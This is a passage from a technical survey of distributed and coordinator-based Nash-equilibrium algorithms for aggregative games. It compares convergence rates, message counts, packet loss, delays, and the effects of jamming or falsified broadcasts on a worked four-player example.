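Players can also average repeatedly before they change their actions. On the 20-player ring, 28 rounds of averaging reduce w to w²⁸ = 0.4997, about the same as on the four-player ring. This saves computation, because the players then need 33 gradient steps instead of 839. But these steps take 33 × 28 = 924 rounds, so the number of messages rises from 33,560 to 36,960.

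That can still be worthwhile if each update takes a lot of computation. In *Network Aggregative Games and Distributed Mean Field Control via Consensus Theory*, Parise, Grammatico and colleagues (2015) use repeated averaging in a scheme where each player chooses a full best response to its estimate. For a building, this can mean planning a whole day's electricity use. Parise and colleagues argue that best responses suit self-interested players, since each player does what is best for itself given its current beliefs.

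Accelerated averaging saves both computation and messages. Each player remembers its previous estimate and moves further in the direction in which averaging is already taking it:

new estimate = (1 + η) × (average over neighbours and itself) − η × (previous estimate).

The weights add up to one, so the total of the estimates stays correct. If η changes from round to round in the optimal way, given by Chebyshev polynomials, six rounds on the 20-player ring reduce disagreement as much as 28 plain rounds. A thousandfold reduction then takes 32 gradient steps, 192 rounds and 7,680 messages, less than a quarter of the original number.

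Acceleration helps more on larger rings, because the number of rounds needed to halve disagreement grows like N² with plain averaging but like N with acceleration. For 100 players, plain averaging needs about 700 rounds and acceleration about 30. However, the best η depends on w, a property of the whole network, so someone has to know or estimate w in advance.

### What the published bounds predict

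Most convergence proofs don't use w. They use the loose bound on averaging mentioned earlier, which covers every network with a given number of players. For links that switch, Belgioioso and colleagues write its factor per round as

(1 − ε/(4N²))^(1/Q),

where ε is the smallest positive weight in W and Q is the number of rounds it takes for the links to connect all the players. Koshal and colleagues conclude from the same bound that poor connectivity, meaning a large Q, slows the estimates down.

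This is a worst-case bound. For the 20-player ring, where ε = ¼ and Q = 1, the factor is so close to one that halving disagreement would take 4,436 rounds, but it actually takes 28. The bound still grows at the right rate for rings, since both numbers grow as N².

The bound does not depend on the shape of a fixed network, except through the weights, because any connected graph has Q = 1. It is even worse for the complete graph than for the ring, since the complete graph has smaller weights. For the complete graph with ε = 1/20, the bound gives about 22,000 rounds to halve disagreement, although the players actually reach full agreement in one. Belgioioso and colleagues list the effect of connectivity on speed as a question for future work.

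The equation for ρ, by contrast, is exact, but only for slopes like those in the running game and a step of ¼. Its main use is to show which features of a network matter.

### Shared constraints and changing games

*Linear convergence in time-varying generalized Nash equilibrium problems* (Bianchi, Benenati and Grammatico, 2023) directly compares the two designs with a shared constraint. It assumes that F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, that the shared constraints are linear equalities with no redundancy, and that players have no constraints of their own. Under these conditions, both designs converge linearly with a constant step α.

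Both versions work like the price-based methods described earlier, except that they update the price using the plain violation instead of the reflected one. In the distributed version, each player again sends its neighbours its estimates of the aggregate, the violation and the price.

Suppose the four players must draw exactly 4 units in total. Their equilibrium is (−1, 0, 2, 3), as before. Calculating the eigenvalues of both algorithms gives:

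| | Coordinator | Four-player ring |
|---|---|---|
| Largest step that converges | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Step used | ⅓ | ⅕ |
| Factor per round | 0.745 | 0.9 |
| Rounds for a thousandfold reduction | 24 | 66 |
| Numbers sent per round | 16 | 24 |

A round on the ring carries only 1.5 times as many numbers as one with a coordinator, and this ratio stays the same for larger fleets. If 100 cars plan 24 time slots with a shared constraint for each slot, a round takes 9,600 numbers with a coordinator and 14,400 on a ring. The designs differ mainly in how many rounds they need.

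Speed matters more when the game keeps changing. Bianchi and colleagues let the players run K rounds for each new version of the game, starting from their previous answer. Suppose the equilibrium moves by at most D between versions and each round multiplies the error by q. The remaining error settles below q^K/(1 − q^K) times D, up to a constant. With K = 1, this bound is D for the coordinator's factor of 0.5 and about 120D for the 20-player ring. With K = 100, the ring's bound falls to 0.8D. The distributed bound has extra terms because the players must correct their estimates whenever the game changes.

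Bianchi and colleagues tested the distributed version on an energy market with six prosumers, households that both use and produce power. The players received new forecasts of demand and generation every 15 minutes. One round per forecast left a significant error, while 100 rounds worked well. That is one round every nine seconds, which most networks can handle easily, but a long ring network would need far more rounds.

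### Who can choose the step sizes?

For the coordinator version, Bianchi and colleagues give a formula for the largest safe step. Working through their proof for the four-player game gives a limit of about 0.0035, roughly a hundredth of the true limit. For the distributed version, they prove only that a safe step exists and omit its value for lack of space.

*The END* (Bianchi and Grammatico, 2024) gives one formula that covers both kinds of information, for games without shared constraints in which players estimate one another's actions. If everyone sees the true actions, the formula gives the familiar limit of 2μ/ℓ², which is 1/9 in the four-player game. The limit falls to about 1/42 if the players estimate all the actions over the ring.

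| Method | Design | What the players or the coordinator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Customised proximal-point | Coordinator | The price rule, the number of players and each player's own resource use |
| Preconditioned forward-backward | Coordinator | The cocoercivity constant of F and everyone's resource use |
| Koshal and colleagues | Distributed | Only an agreed sequence of shrinking steps |
| Belgioioso and colleagues | Distributed | The cocoercivity constant of F, the average resource use and an agreed shrinking sequence |
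| Carnevale and colleagues (TRADES) | Distributed | No usable formula, so users find the steps by trial |

Without a coordinator, players can easily find their average resource use by averaging over the network before they start, but this doesn't give them the cocoercivity constant. A coordinator that doesn't know the constant can still monitor the whole group and reduce the step size if the actions start to oscillate.

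### Sending fewer bits

The message counts above count every number equally, but a number can take 64 bits or just one. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Logarithmic Bit Rates over Digital Channels* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies general games in which each player estimates everyone's actions. With n players and d numbers per action, a full message contains nd numbers, so even a sign quantiser, which sends one bit per number, needs nd bits.

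Their greedy quantiser instead sends a rounded value for the entry that has changed most. Each player keeps a copy of what its neighbours already know about its estimates and sends only corrections to that copy. The scale of the corrections shrinks by a fixed factor each round, so a few bits can describe ever smaller changes. Convergence stays linear if the number of bits is at least the logarithm of a quantity proportional to nd. A second quantiser, called scalarisation, sends one rounded combination of all the entries.

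Ren and colleagues simulated 30 players with five-dimensional actions, so each full message had 150 numbers. On a random graph they report:

| Message | Iterations | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full numbers, 64 bits each | 7,000 | 67.2 million |
| Sign quantiser | 14,000 | 2.1 million |
| Scalarisation | 26,500 | 530,000 |
| Greedy quantiser | 12,100 | 484,000 |

The greedy quantiser used 139 times fewer bits than full messages but needed 1.7 times as many iterations. The exact saving is uncertain. Multiplying the paper's figures for values per iteration, bits per value and iterations gives totals ten times smaller than those it reports for both new quantisers. But this calculation omits the position of each entry the greedy quantiser sends, which takes about eight bits when there are 150 entries.

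If the game were aggregative and the 30 players tracked only the average action, each message would have five numbers instead of 150 before compression. In the four-player game, each message is a single number, so compression can only reduce its precision.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) present a method for aggregative games with a shared constraint in *A Communication-Efficient and Differentially-Private Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm*. Each player randomly rounds its estimate to a point on a grid. On a grid of whole numbers, for example, 2.25 becomes 2 with probability ¾ and 3 with probability ¼, so the rounded value is correct on average. The player sends the rounded value only if it differs from its last message by at least a threshold, which shrinks to zero over time.

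The rounding here doesn't get finer, unlike the rounding of Ren and colleagues' corrections, so the noise never fades and the steps must shrink to average it out. If η_k is the step for mixing estimates and γ_k the step for actions and prices, then Ση_k must be infinite, while Ση_k² and Σγ_k²/η_k must be finite. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence with probability one but give no rate, so smaller messages could still mean more bits in total if high accuracy requires many more rounds.

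Skipping messages can also disturb the tracking. In the published update, a player compares its neighbours' last messages with its own current rounded estimate rather than with its own last message. When that rounded estimate differs from its last message, the players' estimates no longer add up to the right total, and nothing later corrects the error. Keeping the threshold no larger than the grid spacing avoids this, because a player then skips a message only when it would be identical to its last one.

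### Tracking only the parts a player needs

When the aggregate has many parts, each player may need only a few. Bianchi and Grammatico's framework, Estimation Network Design, assigns each part to the players whose cost functions or constraints depend on it, plus enough others to pass the information along.

Their example is a data network in which each user sends traffic along a fixed path and pays for congestion on the links it uses. The aggregate lists the total traffic on every link, but a user needs only the totals for its own path. Two users of the same link may not be able to communicate directly, so a third user may have to store and pass on an estimate of that link's traffic that it doesn't need.

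In a test with 12 users and 12 links in use, each user had to track all 12 totals under the standard method, but only 2.6 on average under the customised method, which also converged more than ten times faster. With 20 users, the customised method reduced communication by 99%. With the same step sizes, the standard method failed to converge with 24 or more users, while the customised one still worked with 50.

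To get this saving, someone first has to find, for each part of the aggregate, the smallest connected network that includes all the players who need it. This is the Steiner tree problem, which is hard to solve exactly for large networks, though good approximate methods exist. The preparation is most useful when players solve similar games repeatedly, because the assignment stays valid as long as the paths don't change.

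There is nothing to gain in the four-player game, because every player needs its single average. There might be something to gain in a car fleet if the cars plug in at different hours, because each car needs the average only for the hours when it can charge.

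## How do the two designs cope with congestion, delay and lost messages?

Many aggregative games model congestion. Drivers compete for road space, and in the communication networks that motivated Koshal and colleagues, the aggregate measures how busy each link is. The messages that players exchange to find an equilibrium can also congest the links that carry them, but this is a separate problem. For example, electric cars may overload a power line by charging while the network that carries their messages is almost idle.

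Congestion is a common argument against coordinators. Odeyomi, Ogunfunmi and Laba (2025), in *Differentially Private Online Distributed Aggregative Games*, write that coordinator-based methods may perform worse when the network is congested. Their simulation of five firms has no coordinator, so it doesn't test this claim, but a simple model shows when it is true.

### How long a round takes

*Throughput-Optimal Topology Design for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues, 2020) models the time per round when organisations train a machine-learning model together. In this model, a message's delay consists of the sender's computing time, the latency of the path (the delay even for an empty message) and the transmission time. A node that receives several messages at once divides its link's capacity among them, so transmission takes longer the more neighbours the node has.

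Suppose that all nodes have equally fast links, all messages are equally long, latency and computing take no time, and the coordinator answers everyone with one short broadcast. A round then lasts as long as the busiest node needs to receive its messages. This takes N message times with a coordinator, and d message times in the fully distributed design if each player has d neighbours.

On the 20-player ring, the busiest node receives 2 messages per round, compared with 20 with a coordinator. But the ring needs 839 rounds to reduce the error a thousandfold, while the coordinator needs 10, so over the whole run the busiest node receives about 1,680 messages on the ring and 200 with a coordinator. Even if congestion were the only source of delay, the coordinator would be faster.

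On a network with w = 0.5, the players need only 33 rounds, so a run takes 33d message times, compared with 10N for the coordinator. The coordinator is therefore slower once N exceeds about 3.3d. A large random network where everyone has 17 neighbours and weights all estimates equally has w close to 0.5 regardless of its size, so the coordinator is slower there above about 56 players. With fewer neighbours, each round is shorter but the players need more rounds. The run is shortest with about nine neighbours, when each player receives about 480 messages in total, and the coordinator is then slower above roughly 50 players.

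These turning points depend on the assumptions. If the coordinator has to send each player a separate reply, its round takes 2N message times, because it can't reply until it has received all the reports. The turning point then falls from 3.3d to 1.6d. If the coordinator's link is ten times as fast as a player's, which is realistic for a server, the turning point rises to 33d.

### Adding up along the way

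A coordinator needs only the sum of the actions, so it doesn't have to receive every report itself. Suppose the 20 players report to four local hubs, five players to each, and each hub sends the coordinator the sum of its reports. The busiest node now receives 5 messages per round. The players still need only 10 rounds, because the coordinator still gets the exact sum.

Larger fleets can use more levels. With 10,000 players and a tree in which every node adds up ten reports, a round takes 40 message times instead of 10,000. However, each message now makes four hops up and four down, and losing one message just below the top means losing the reports of 1,000 players.

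The four hubs can also work without a coordinator by tracking the average among themselves on a ring. If every hub serves the same number of players, the hubs' estimates follow the same equations as in the four-player game, so they need 33 rounds.

| Arrangement of 20 players | Messages to the busiest node per round | Rounds | Messages to the busiest node in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with four local hubs | 5 | 10 | 50 |
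| Complete graph | 19 | 10 | 190 |
| Coordinator | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Four hubs on a ring, no coordinator | 7 | 33 | 231 |
| Ring plus links to players four places away | 4 | 62 | 248 |
| Ring | 2 | 839 | 1,678 |

In *A Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games on Directed Communication Graphs*, Arefizadeh and Nedić in effect give every player its own summation. For each player j, the other players pass their contributions along one-way links to j, where the contributions stay. This avoids needing balanced weights, but the players run all N summations at once. With 20 players, each message carries 19 numbers instead of one, which makes congestion worse.

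### Short messages and long distances

In many aggregative games, the messages are so short that latency matters more than capacity. A charging plan for 24 time slots, at 64 bits per slot, takes about 0.015 milliseconds to send over a 100 Mb/s link, leaving out packet headers. If the path has a latency of 20 milliseconds, a round with a coordinator takes 40 milliseconds for the two trips plus 0.015 milliseconds for each car's upload. The uploads take as long as the two trips when there are about 2,600 cars.

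Latency favours the design with fewer rounds. With these figures, 20 cars need about 0.4 seconds with a coordinator and 17 seconds on a ring. The random network with 17 neighbours per car becomes faster than the coordinator at about 1,700 cars rather than 56. Latency also weakens the case for trees, because every level adds two trips to each round.

### When reports reach the coordinator late

A coordinator that waits for every report is as slow as the slowest player. If each of 20 players is late in 5% of rounds, independently of the others, at least one report is late in 64% of rounds. A player on a ring waits for only its two neighbours, and all three are on time in 86% of rounds. Late players elsewhere on the ring can still delay it in later rounds.

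In both designs, a player that is always slow holds up everyone if the players wait for one another. A slow link can have a smaller effect. Marfoq and colleagues show that the long-run time per round is the highest average link delay around any loop in the network. Suppose messages travel one way around a ring of four players, and three links take 1 second while the fourth takes 5. A round then takes 2 seconds on average, because several messages can be on the slow link at once. If messages travel both ways and each link has the same delay in both directions, the two players at the slow link wait for each other, and a round takes 5 seconds.

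A coordinator can use each late player's last report instead of waiting for a new one. The broadcast average is then out of date, so the players need smaller steps. In the four-player game, suppose everyone responds to the average from one round earlier. With a step of ¼, which is ideal without delay, the average goes 0, 3, 4.5, 2.25, −0.375 and never settles. The players converge only with steps below ¼, or below about 0.18 if the average is two rounds old.

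With a one-round delay, the best step is about 0.13, which reduces the error a thousandfold in 22 rounds, compared with 10 rounds without the delay. Using old reports therefore saves time only if waiting for new ones would make each round more than about 2.2 times as long.

Another option is to average only the reports that arrive. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) proves that this keeps the average correct in expectation when machines train one model and messages are lost at random. The proof relies on every machine's report having the same expected value, which is not true of players with different actions. If player 4's reports never arrive in the four-player game, the average covers only the other three players, and the players settle at an average draw of 2.44 instead of 2.

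If the coordinator remembers each player's last report, this problem no longer arises once the player has reported its final action. Each report contains the player's current action, so the next one to arrive makes up for any that were lost, and the coordinator needs no special mechanism to recover.

### When a message between neighbours disappears

Tracking doesn't recover so easily, because it preserves any error in the sum of the estimates. After the first round on the four-player ring, the players hold the estimates (2, 2.5, 3.5, 4). If player 4's next message to player 1 is lost and player 1 substitutes its own estimate, it computes 2.125 instead of 2.625. Player 4 still receives player 1's message, so nothing offsets the missing 0.5.

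The players therefore end up at an average draw of 2.083 instead of 2, although every one of them followed the rules.

If the link had failed in both directions, the two errors would have cancelled, because player 1 would have been 0.5 too low and player 4 0.5 too high. Theorems about switching networks rely on this cancellation, so they don't cover ordinary packet loss, which can affect only one direction. For example, *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games* (2024) cites failing equipment as a reason to study networks that disconnect from time to time, but it requires the weights to stay balanced.

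*On the Convergence Rate of Average Consensus and Distributed Optimization* (Su, 2016) analyses a repair for push-sum that uses running totals. Over each link, a player sends the total of everything it has sent so far instead of only the latest share. The receiver adds the difference between this total and the last one it received.

On the ring, player 4's shares for player 1 are 1 in the second round and 0.5 in the third. If the second-round message is lost, player 1 next receives a running total of 1.5 and adds all of it, which recovers the lost share. Until then, the push-sum counters limit the error. Player 1 holds 1.625 units but is also missing a quarter of the weight, so its counter is 0.75 and its estimate is 1.625/0.75 ≈ 2.17.

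Neither the sender nor the receiver has to know that a message was lost, as long as every link works at least once in any B rounds. Su proves that the error shrinks geometrically, but the guaranteed rate is very low. For the four-player ring with B = 2, the bound shrinks by one part in 387 million every nine rounds. Su says the bound may not be tight. The usual alternative is for receivers to acknowledge messages and senders to repeat lost ones, but Su warns that this can slow convergence.

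Noise in the messages causes a similar problem. If random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 enter each player's averaging step on the four-player ring, the error in the mean estimate grows like a random walk and reaches about 0.5 after 10,000 rounds. *A Robust Gradient Tracking Method for Distributed Optimization over Directed Networks* (2020) also uses running totals to solve this. The players track the sum of all past values and use the difference between successive sums, so the mean of these differences contains only the latest noise.

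Other methods for handling lost messages in distributed optimisation use memory. In *Self-Healing First-Order Distributed Optimization with Packet Loss* (2023), a player replaces a missing message with a prediction based on the previous one, and after a set number of missing messages it treats the link as cut. *ADMM-Tracking Gradient for Distributed Optimization over Asynchronous and Unreliable Networks* (2023) proves linear convergence even when messages are lost and some players are inactive. Both methods are for players who cooperate to minimise a common objective, so their guarantees don't automatically apply to games.

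Players can also avoid the problem by estimating everyone's action instead of the aggregate, but this requires longer messages, which is a drawback on congested links. Bianchi and Grammatico (2021) note in *Fully distributed Nash equilibrium seeking over time-varying communication networks* that bounded noise in the messages causes only a bounded error in their method of this kind. The network may change every round but must be connected in each one.

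### Players that never wait

Late messages also disturb tracking, even if they all arrive. Suppose every message on the four-player ring takes one extra round. Each player sends half its estimate to its neighbours in every round, so a third of the total is always in transit and the players underestimate the average by a third. With small enough steps, they would settle at an average draw of 2.57 instead of 2.

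Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Asynchronous Networked Aggregative Games*, solve this with push-sum counters. The counters are delayed in the same way, so they also fall to two thirds, and dividing by them gives the correct average. Each player stores incoming messages until it is ready to update:

1. It adds up all the shares and all the counters it has received since its last update, including its own, and divides one sum by the other to estimate the average.
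2. It compares its own count of updates with its neighbours' counts and takes a larger step if it has fallen behind.
3. It adds its change in action to its share of the total, then splits the share and the counter equally among itself and its neighbours.

If a player is due to take step 25 and a neighbour has reached step 30, the player takes steps 25 to 30 as one large step. This keeps the players' total step sizes close together, which the convergence proof uses.

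Zhu and colleagues prove convergence for strictly monotone games with bounded actions and shrinking step sizes. Delays and pauses between updates may vary but must stay below a limit that the players don't need to know. Gossip also lets players act at different times, but Koshal and colleagues model each exchange as instantaneous, so no message is in transit when another pair updates.

The proof by Zhu and colleagues requires every message to arrive eventually. Sending running totals could remove that restriction, because a lost message would then have the same effect as a delayed one, but the combined method would need its own proof.

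Odeyomi and colleagues consider a harder case, in which the game changes and players learn their costs late. Their bound on the players' average excess cost grows with the square of the longest delay. In their simulation, the firms' average losses still settled with random delays of up to 10 rounds, though less well than with a fixed delay of 2 on one link.

Two problems cast doubt on the general guarantee. The bound has no term for how fast the equilibrium moves, yet no method can track the equilibrium of a game that changes unpredictably every round. The firms also estimate the aggregate using a weight matrix whose rows sum to one but whose columns may not. Without correcting the estimates, they can agree on the wrong average even without delays.

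### What the measurements show

No published experiment appears to compare the two designs for an aggregative game on a real, congested network. The nearest is a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, who ran 20 firms on separate processor cores, with random computing times and message delays averaging 5 milliseconds. Their asynchronous method was faster than its synchronous version. The asynchronous method was fastest on a complete graph and slowest on a one-way ring. It was slower on a star than on a network in which each firm sent messages to five others, because the star's central firm delayed the others. However, that firm was an ordinary player, not a coordinator that sends back the exact average.

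Machine learning offers more measurements. Lian and colleagues published an influential comparison of central and decentralised training in 2017, and later experiments confirm that decentralisation helps most on slow links. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a language model on 32 processors: averaging across all of them and averaging in random pairs. Pairwise averaging made training steps four times as fast at 100 Mb/s and 2.3 times as fast at 1 Gb/s, but only 4% faster at 100 Gb/s.

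Other experiments on fast links found small to moderate gains. *From promise to practice* (2024) reports gains of 3% to 7% for an image classifier. In *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026), decentralised training took 85% as long as synchronised training when both ran on one machine with eight processors, and 78% as long when both ran on four such machines.

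Communicating less often can also make a slow network tolerable. In the training run described in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), four workers in three countries averaged their models only once every 500 steps. Averaging took 6.9% of the time, although the fastest worker also had to wait for the others.

Most of these experiments compare averaging among all participants with averaging among a few, without a coordinator in either case. Marfoq and colleagues do compare their networks with a central server. They calculate that training is nine times as fast with their networks as with the server on realistic models of the Internet with 10 Gb/s access links, and that the gain is larger with slower links.

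An aggregative game is unlikely to see the same gain. Marfoq and colleagues focus on the time per round because experiments suggest that the choice of network has little effect on how many rounds training needs. In the game, however, moving from a coordinator to a 20-player ring multiplies the number of rounds by 84. Making rounds four times as fast, as in the slowest setting tested by Kolehmainen and colleagues, would reduce the total time only on networks with w below about 0.57. Training a machine-learning model also involves sending millions or billions of numbers, so relieving a busy link helps far more there than in a game whose players exchange a single average.

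## What happens when the coordinator or the links are attacked?

Coordinator-based methods assume that the coordinator works and sends truthful information. Belgioioso and Grammatico describe it as a "reliable central coordinator", and Shakarami, De Persis and Monshizadeh (2019), in *Privacy and Robustness Guarantees in Distributed Dynamics for Aggregative Games*, note that researchers often take its trustworthiness for granted. An attacker can make the coordinator unavailable or falsify the price or the average it broadcasts.

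### The coordinator goes silent

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods or jams a network so that legitimate messages don't get through. The harm depends on how the players react. Suppose the coordinator of the four-player game broadcasts an average of 3 in the second round and then goes silent. If the players keep taking gradient steps using that average, they end up at (−2, −1, 1, 2). If they stop moving, they lose only time, because they can resume from the same point later.

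Stopping the updates is not enough if the players are already drawing power from a shared line. In the example where the line's capacity drops to 4, the players still draw 7.36 units after three rounds. If the coordinator disappears at that point and every player keeps its current draw, the line stays overloaded. A safer rule is for each player to fall back to an agreed share of 1 unit. This even split is an equilibrium, so no player gains by deviating alone, but the players' combined benefit is 30 instead of the 45 they would get at the variational equilibrium.

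A similar fallback worked in February 2022, when an attack on the satellite operator Viasat cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Central Europe. The turbines kept generating because each one could run on its own controls.

### A false average

Suppose the coordinator reports x̄ + e instead of x̄. Player i then comes to rest when

2x_i + 4(x̄ + e) = b_i.

Averaging over the players gives 6x̄ + 4e = 12, so x̄ = 2 − ⅔e. Substituting this back shows that every player's action also shifts by −⅔e.

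If the coordinator reports an average that is 1.5 too low, the players settle at (1, 2, 4, 5). The true average rises from 2 to 3, but the coordinator reports 1.5. The players therefore expect a price of 6 per unit but pay 12. Every player is worse off, by between 4.5 (player 1) and 16.5 (player 4).

The players converge as fast as they would with an honest coordinator, so smooth convergence is no evidence that the broadcast is true. Feedback limits the damage, because when players draw more, they raise the average that the coordinator reports. If the attacker instead freezes the broadcast at 0.5, which is also 1.5 below the equilibrium value, this feedback is lost and the players settle at (3, 4, 6, 7).

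An attacker can shift the players' actions further by sending different errors to different players. If the average that player i receives is off by e_i and the mean error is ē, player i's action shifts by −2e_i + (4/3)ē. Errors that sum to zero therefore move each player three times as far as an error of the same size sent to everyone. If players 1 and 2 receive an average that is 1.5 too low and players 3 and 4 receive one that is 1.5 too high, they settle at (3, 4, 0, 1). The true average is still 2, so a meter on the power line would show nothing unusual.

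A player can also benefit from an attack. If player 4 gains control of the coordinator and overstates the average by 1.5 to the other players, they cut back and player 4 expands. The players settle at (−1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 5.5), and player 4's cost falls from −24 to about −45.

Deceiving one player can change every player's action. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies players who learn only from the payoffs they observe. The attack alters one player's observed payoffs so that its best action appears to be a distance δ from the true one. In the four-player game, making player 1's best action look 2 units too high moves play to (2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5). This is 2.65 from the equilibrium, while the paper's bound guarantees a distance of at least 0.67.

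The attacker needs to falsify payoffs less over time because the false payoff equals the true one at the new resting point. The total falsification therefore grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Yao and colleagues also find that faster algorithms are easier to mislead.

This trick doesn't work on players who know their own cost functions. Given the true average, such a player would compute a nonzero slope at the false resting point and move away. An attacker who controls the coordinator must therefore keep sending false averages to hold the players there. Once the attacker stops, the players return to near the equilibrium within about ten rounds.

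### A false price

With a shared limit, it matters whether the attacker controls the coordinator or only its outgoing messages. Suppose the line can carry 4 units and the attacker subtracts 3 from every price on its way to the players. The players draw too much, so the coordinator sees the excess in their reports and raises its price to 9. The players then receive the correct price of 6 and settle at (−1, 0, 2, 3) despite the attack.

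The same feedback corrects a false average if the limit binds. Understating the average by 1.5 has the same effect as a discount of 6 per unit, which the coordinator cancels by raising the price from 6 to 12. The line is still overloaded while the price rises.

If the attacker controls the price itself, nothing corrects a wrong price. At a fixed price λ, the players draw 8 − ⅔λ units in total, so a price of 3 puts 6 units on a line built for 4, and a price above 6 leaves capacity unused.

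Unequal prices are harder to notice. If the four players receive the separate prices that sustain the even split, they fill the line exactly and can discover the fraud only by comparing prices.

False prices can also make demand swing out of control. Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, analyse an operator that adjusts the electricity price in proportion to the gap between supply and demand. They find that the system stays stable if the attacker raises the prices that consumers see, or sends old prices to fewer than half of them. It can become unstable if the attacker lowers the prices or sends old ones to more than half. In simulations of a distribution system with 1,405 consumers, such attacks overloaded lines and transformers.

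These thresholds depend on how the price and the demand adjust to each other. In the four-player game without a line limit and with a step of ¼, the danger is in overstating the average, because the actions swing more and more widely once the reported average exceeds 1.5 times the true one. Old averages do less harm in this game than in the pricing system. If three of the four players always receive the average from a fixed number of rounds ago, play still converges, however large that number is.

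A price that is too high can also cause harm when demand can shift in time. *Web-Based Platform for Evaluation of Resilient and Transactive Smart-Grids* (2022) simulates an attack that raises the market price to its maximum at 10 a.m. In the simulation, air conditioners first use less power and let the houses warm up. Many of them then start cooling at about the same time, which creates a peak in demand at noon.

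### Does removing the coordinator remove the weak point?

*Nash Equilibrium Seeking for General Linear Systems with Disturbance Rejection* (2021) cites possible attacks on the coordinator as one reason to prefer fully distributed methods. But a network without a coordinator can still have a cut vertex, which is a node whose removal splits the network. Examples are the hub of a star and every player on a line except the two at the ends.

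A ring has no cut vertex, but an attacker can split it by disabling two players that aren't neighbours, or any two links. To split the 20-player ring in which each player is also linked to the players four places away, the attacker has to disable at least four players.

If an attack splits the network, the algorithm keeps running but doesn't approach the equilibrium. Suppose an attacker jams links 2–3 and 4–1 of the four-player ring from the start. Each pair that is still connected uses its own average in place of the average of all four players, and the players settle at (1, 2, 2, 3) instead of the equilibrium (0, 1, 3, 4). When the links return, the players reach the equilibrium, because jamming a link in both directions leaves the total of the estimates correct.

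Taking a single player offline can do more lasting damage. Suppose the ring is at equilibrium when an attack disconnects player 4 and its draw falls to zero. Its neighbours notice that it has stopped communicating, but they don't know how much it was drawing. The other three keep their estimate of 2 and stay at (0, 1, 3), although the true average has dropped to 1 and the equilibrium of the remaining game is (0.8, 1.8, 3.8). A coordinator that knows each player's last report can subtract player 4's from the total.

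So with ordinary tracking, every player is a minor point of failure. The players may also depend on shared infrastructure, such as a single telephone company or piece of software. Tan and colleagues point out that an attacker could give many smart meters old prices by attacking the time servers that set the meters' clocks.

### How much jamming can the players tolerate?

The best-developed results concern jamming that blocks every link at once. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Quantized distributed Nash equilibrium seeking under DoS attacks*, describe an attack by two numbers. One is 1/T, the long-run share of time during which messages fail. The other is τ_D, the average time between the starts of attacks. If the players try to send messages every Δ seconds, they reach the equilibrium as long as

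1/T + Δ/τ_D < 1.

The second term is needed because even a momentary attack can destroy a message. An attacker who knows the timetable can block every message with a very short pulse. The share of time under attack is then almost zero, but τ_D equals Δ and the sum reaches 1. No method can guarantee convergence beyond this limit, because the attacker may be blocking every message.

The players tolerate so much jamming because they keep their actions, estimates and message precision unchanged whenever an expected message fails to arrive. Normally they round more finely as they approach the equilibrium, but if they kept doing so during an attack, the next correction could be too large for the message format.

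In one simulation, five users of heating and cooling played a game in which the energy price rose with total use. Fifty attacks blocked communication for 1,465 of the 1,500 seconds, but the players still converged by communicating in the remaining 35 seconds.

Freezing also works with a coordinator, since only successful rounds count toward convergence. If a jammer blocks about 97.7% of rounds, as in that simulation, a thousandfold reduction in error in the four-player game takes about 430 rounds with a coordinator and 1,400 on the ring. Needing fewer rounds is therefore an advantage when jamming affects everyone equally. The distributed design does better when an attacker can silence one node but not the whole network.

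Players can also keep moving during an attack, using whatever links survive. Feng and Hu (2020), in *Attack-Resilient Distributed Algorithms for Exponential Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, analyse this case in continuous time, with attacks on individual links. Their measure of the error shrinks at a rate λ_a when the network is clear and may grow at a rate λ_b during attacks. Apart from a correction for how often attacks start, the share of time under attack must stay below

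λ_a/(λ_a + λ_b).

If the error can grow as fast during attacks as it shrinks between them, convergence is guaranteed only when attacks are active less than half the time. This limit is much stricter than the one for players who freeze during attacks, because their error doesn't grow. The guarantee also requires a minimum average time between attacks, because each switch between attack and no attack can add to the bound on the error.

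In Feng and Hu's algorithm, if player i stops hearing from player j, it tells player j, and both ignore the link until it recovers. They compared this algorithm with an existing one that lacks such protection, using a Cournot game with six firms. Under attack, players using the existing algorithm neither agreed with one another nor reached the equilibrium, while those using the protected algorithm did both.

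In both papers the players estimate everyone's actions rather than an aggregate. *A Distributed Robust Two-Time-Scale Switched Algorithm for Constrained Aggregative Games* (Wang, Teel and colleagues, 2023) considers network attacks in aggregative games where each player has its own constraints.

An attacker who jams different links at different times may achieve little. The four-player ring with alternating links still reached the exact average, although half its links were down in every round. In *Robust Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking Subject to Communication Constraints*, Liu, Lu and colleagues require only that the links connect the players over repeated windows of time, and they also allow unknown delays. To stop such a method permanently, the attacker has to keep the same groups of players disconnected from each other.

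### Forged messages between neighbours

In ordinary tracking, one forged message can permanently bias the players' estimates. With weights of ¼ on the four-player ring, a single message that is 24 too low reduces the sum of the estimates by 6 and their mean by 1.5. The players end up at (1, 2, 4, 5). A dishonest coordinator would have to lie in every round to keep them there. Twenty-four messages that are each 1 too low have the same effect and are harder to notice.

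The method of Shakarami and colleagues doesn't have this weakness. Like the continuous-time method for switching networks, it pulls each estimate towards the player's own action, so an error in the mean estimate fades. It also removes that method's requirement that the corrections sum to zero at the start. Each player uses only the differences between its own correction and its neighbours', and over two-way links these differences cancel whatever the corrections add up to.

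Shakarami and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances to the updates cause only bounded deviations from the equilibrium, but an attacker who keeps forging messages can still prevent the players from reaching it. In *Attack-Resilient Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Networked Games Under Unbounded FDI Attacks* (2026), Feng, Shi and colleagues address false data of unknown and unlimited size and test their method in an experiment.

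### Defending a coordinator

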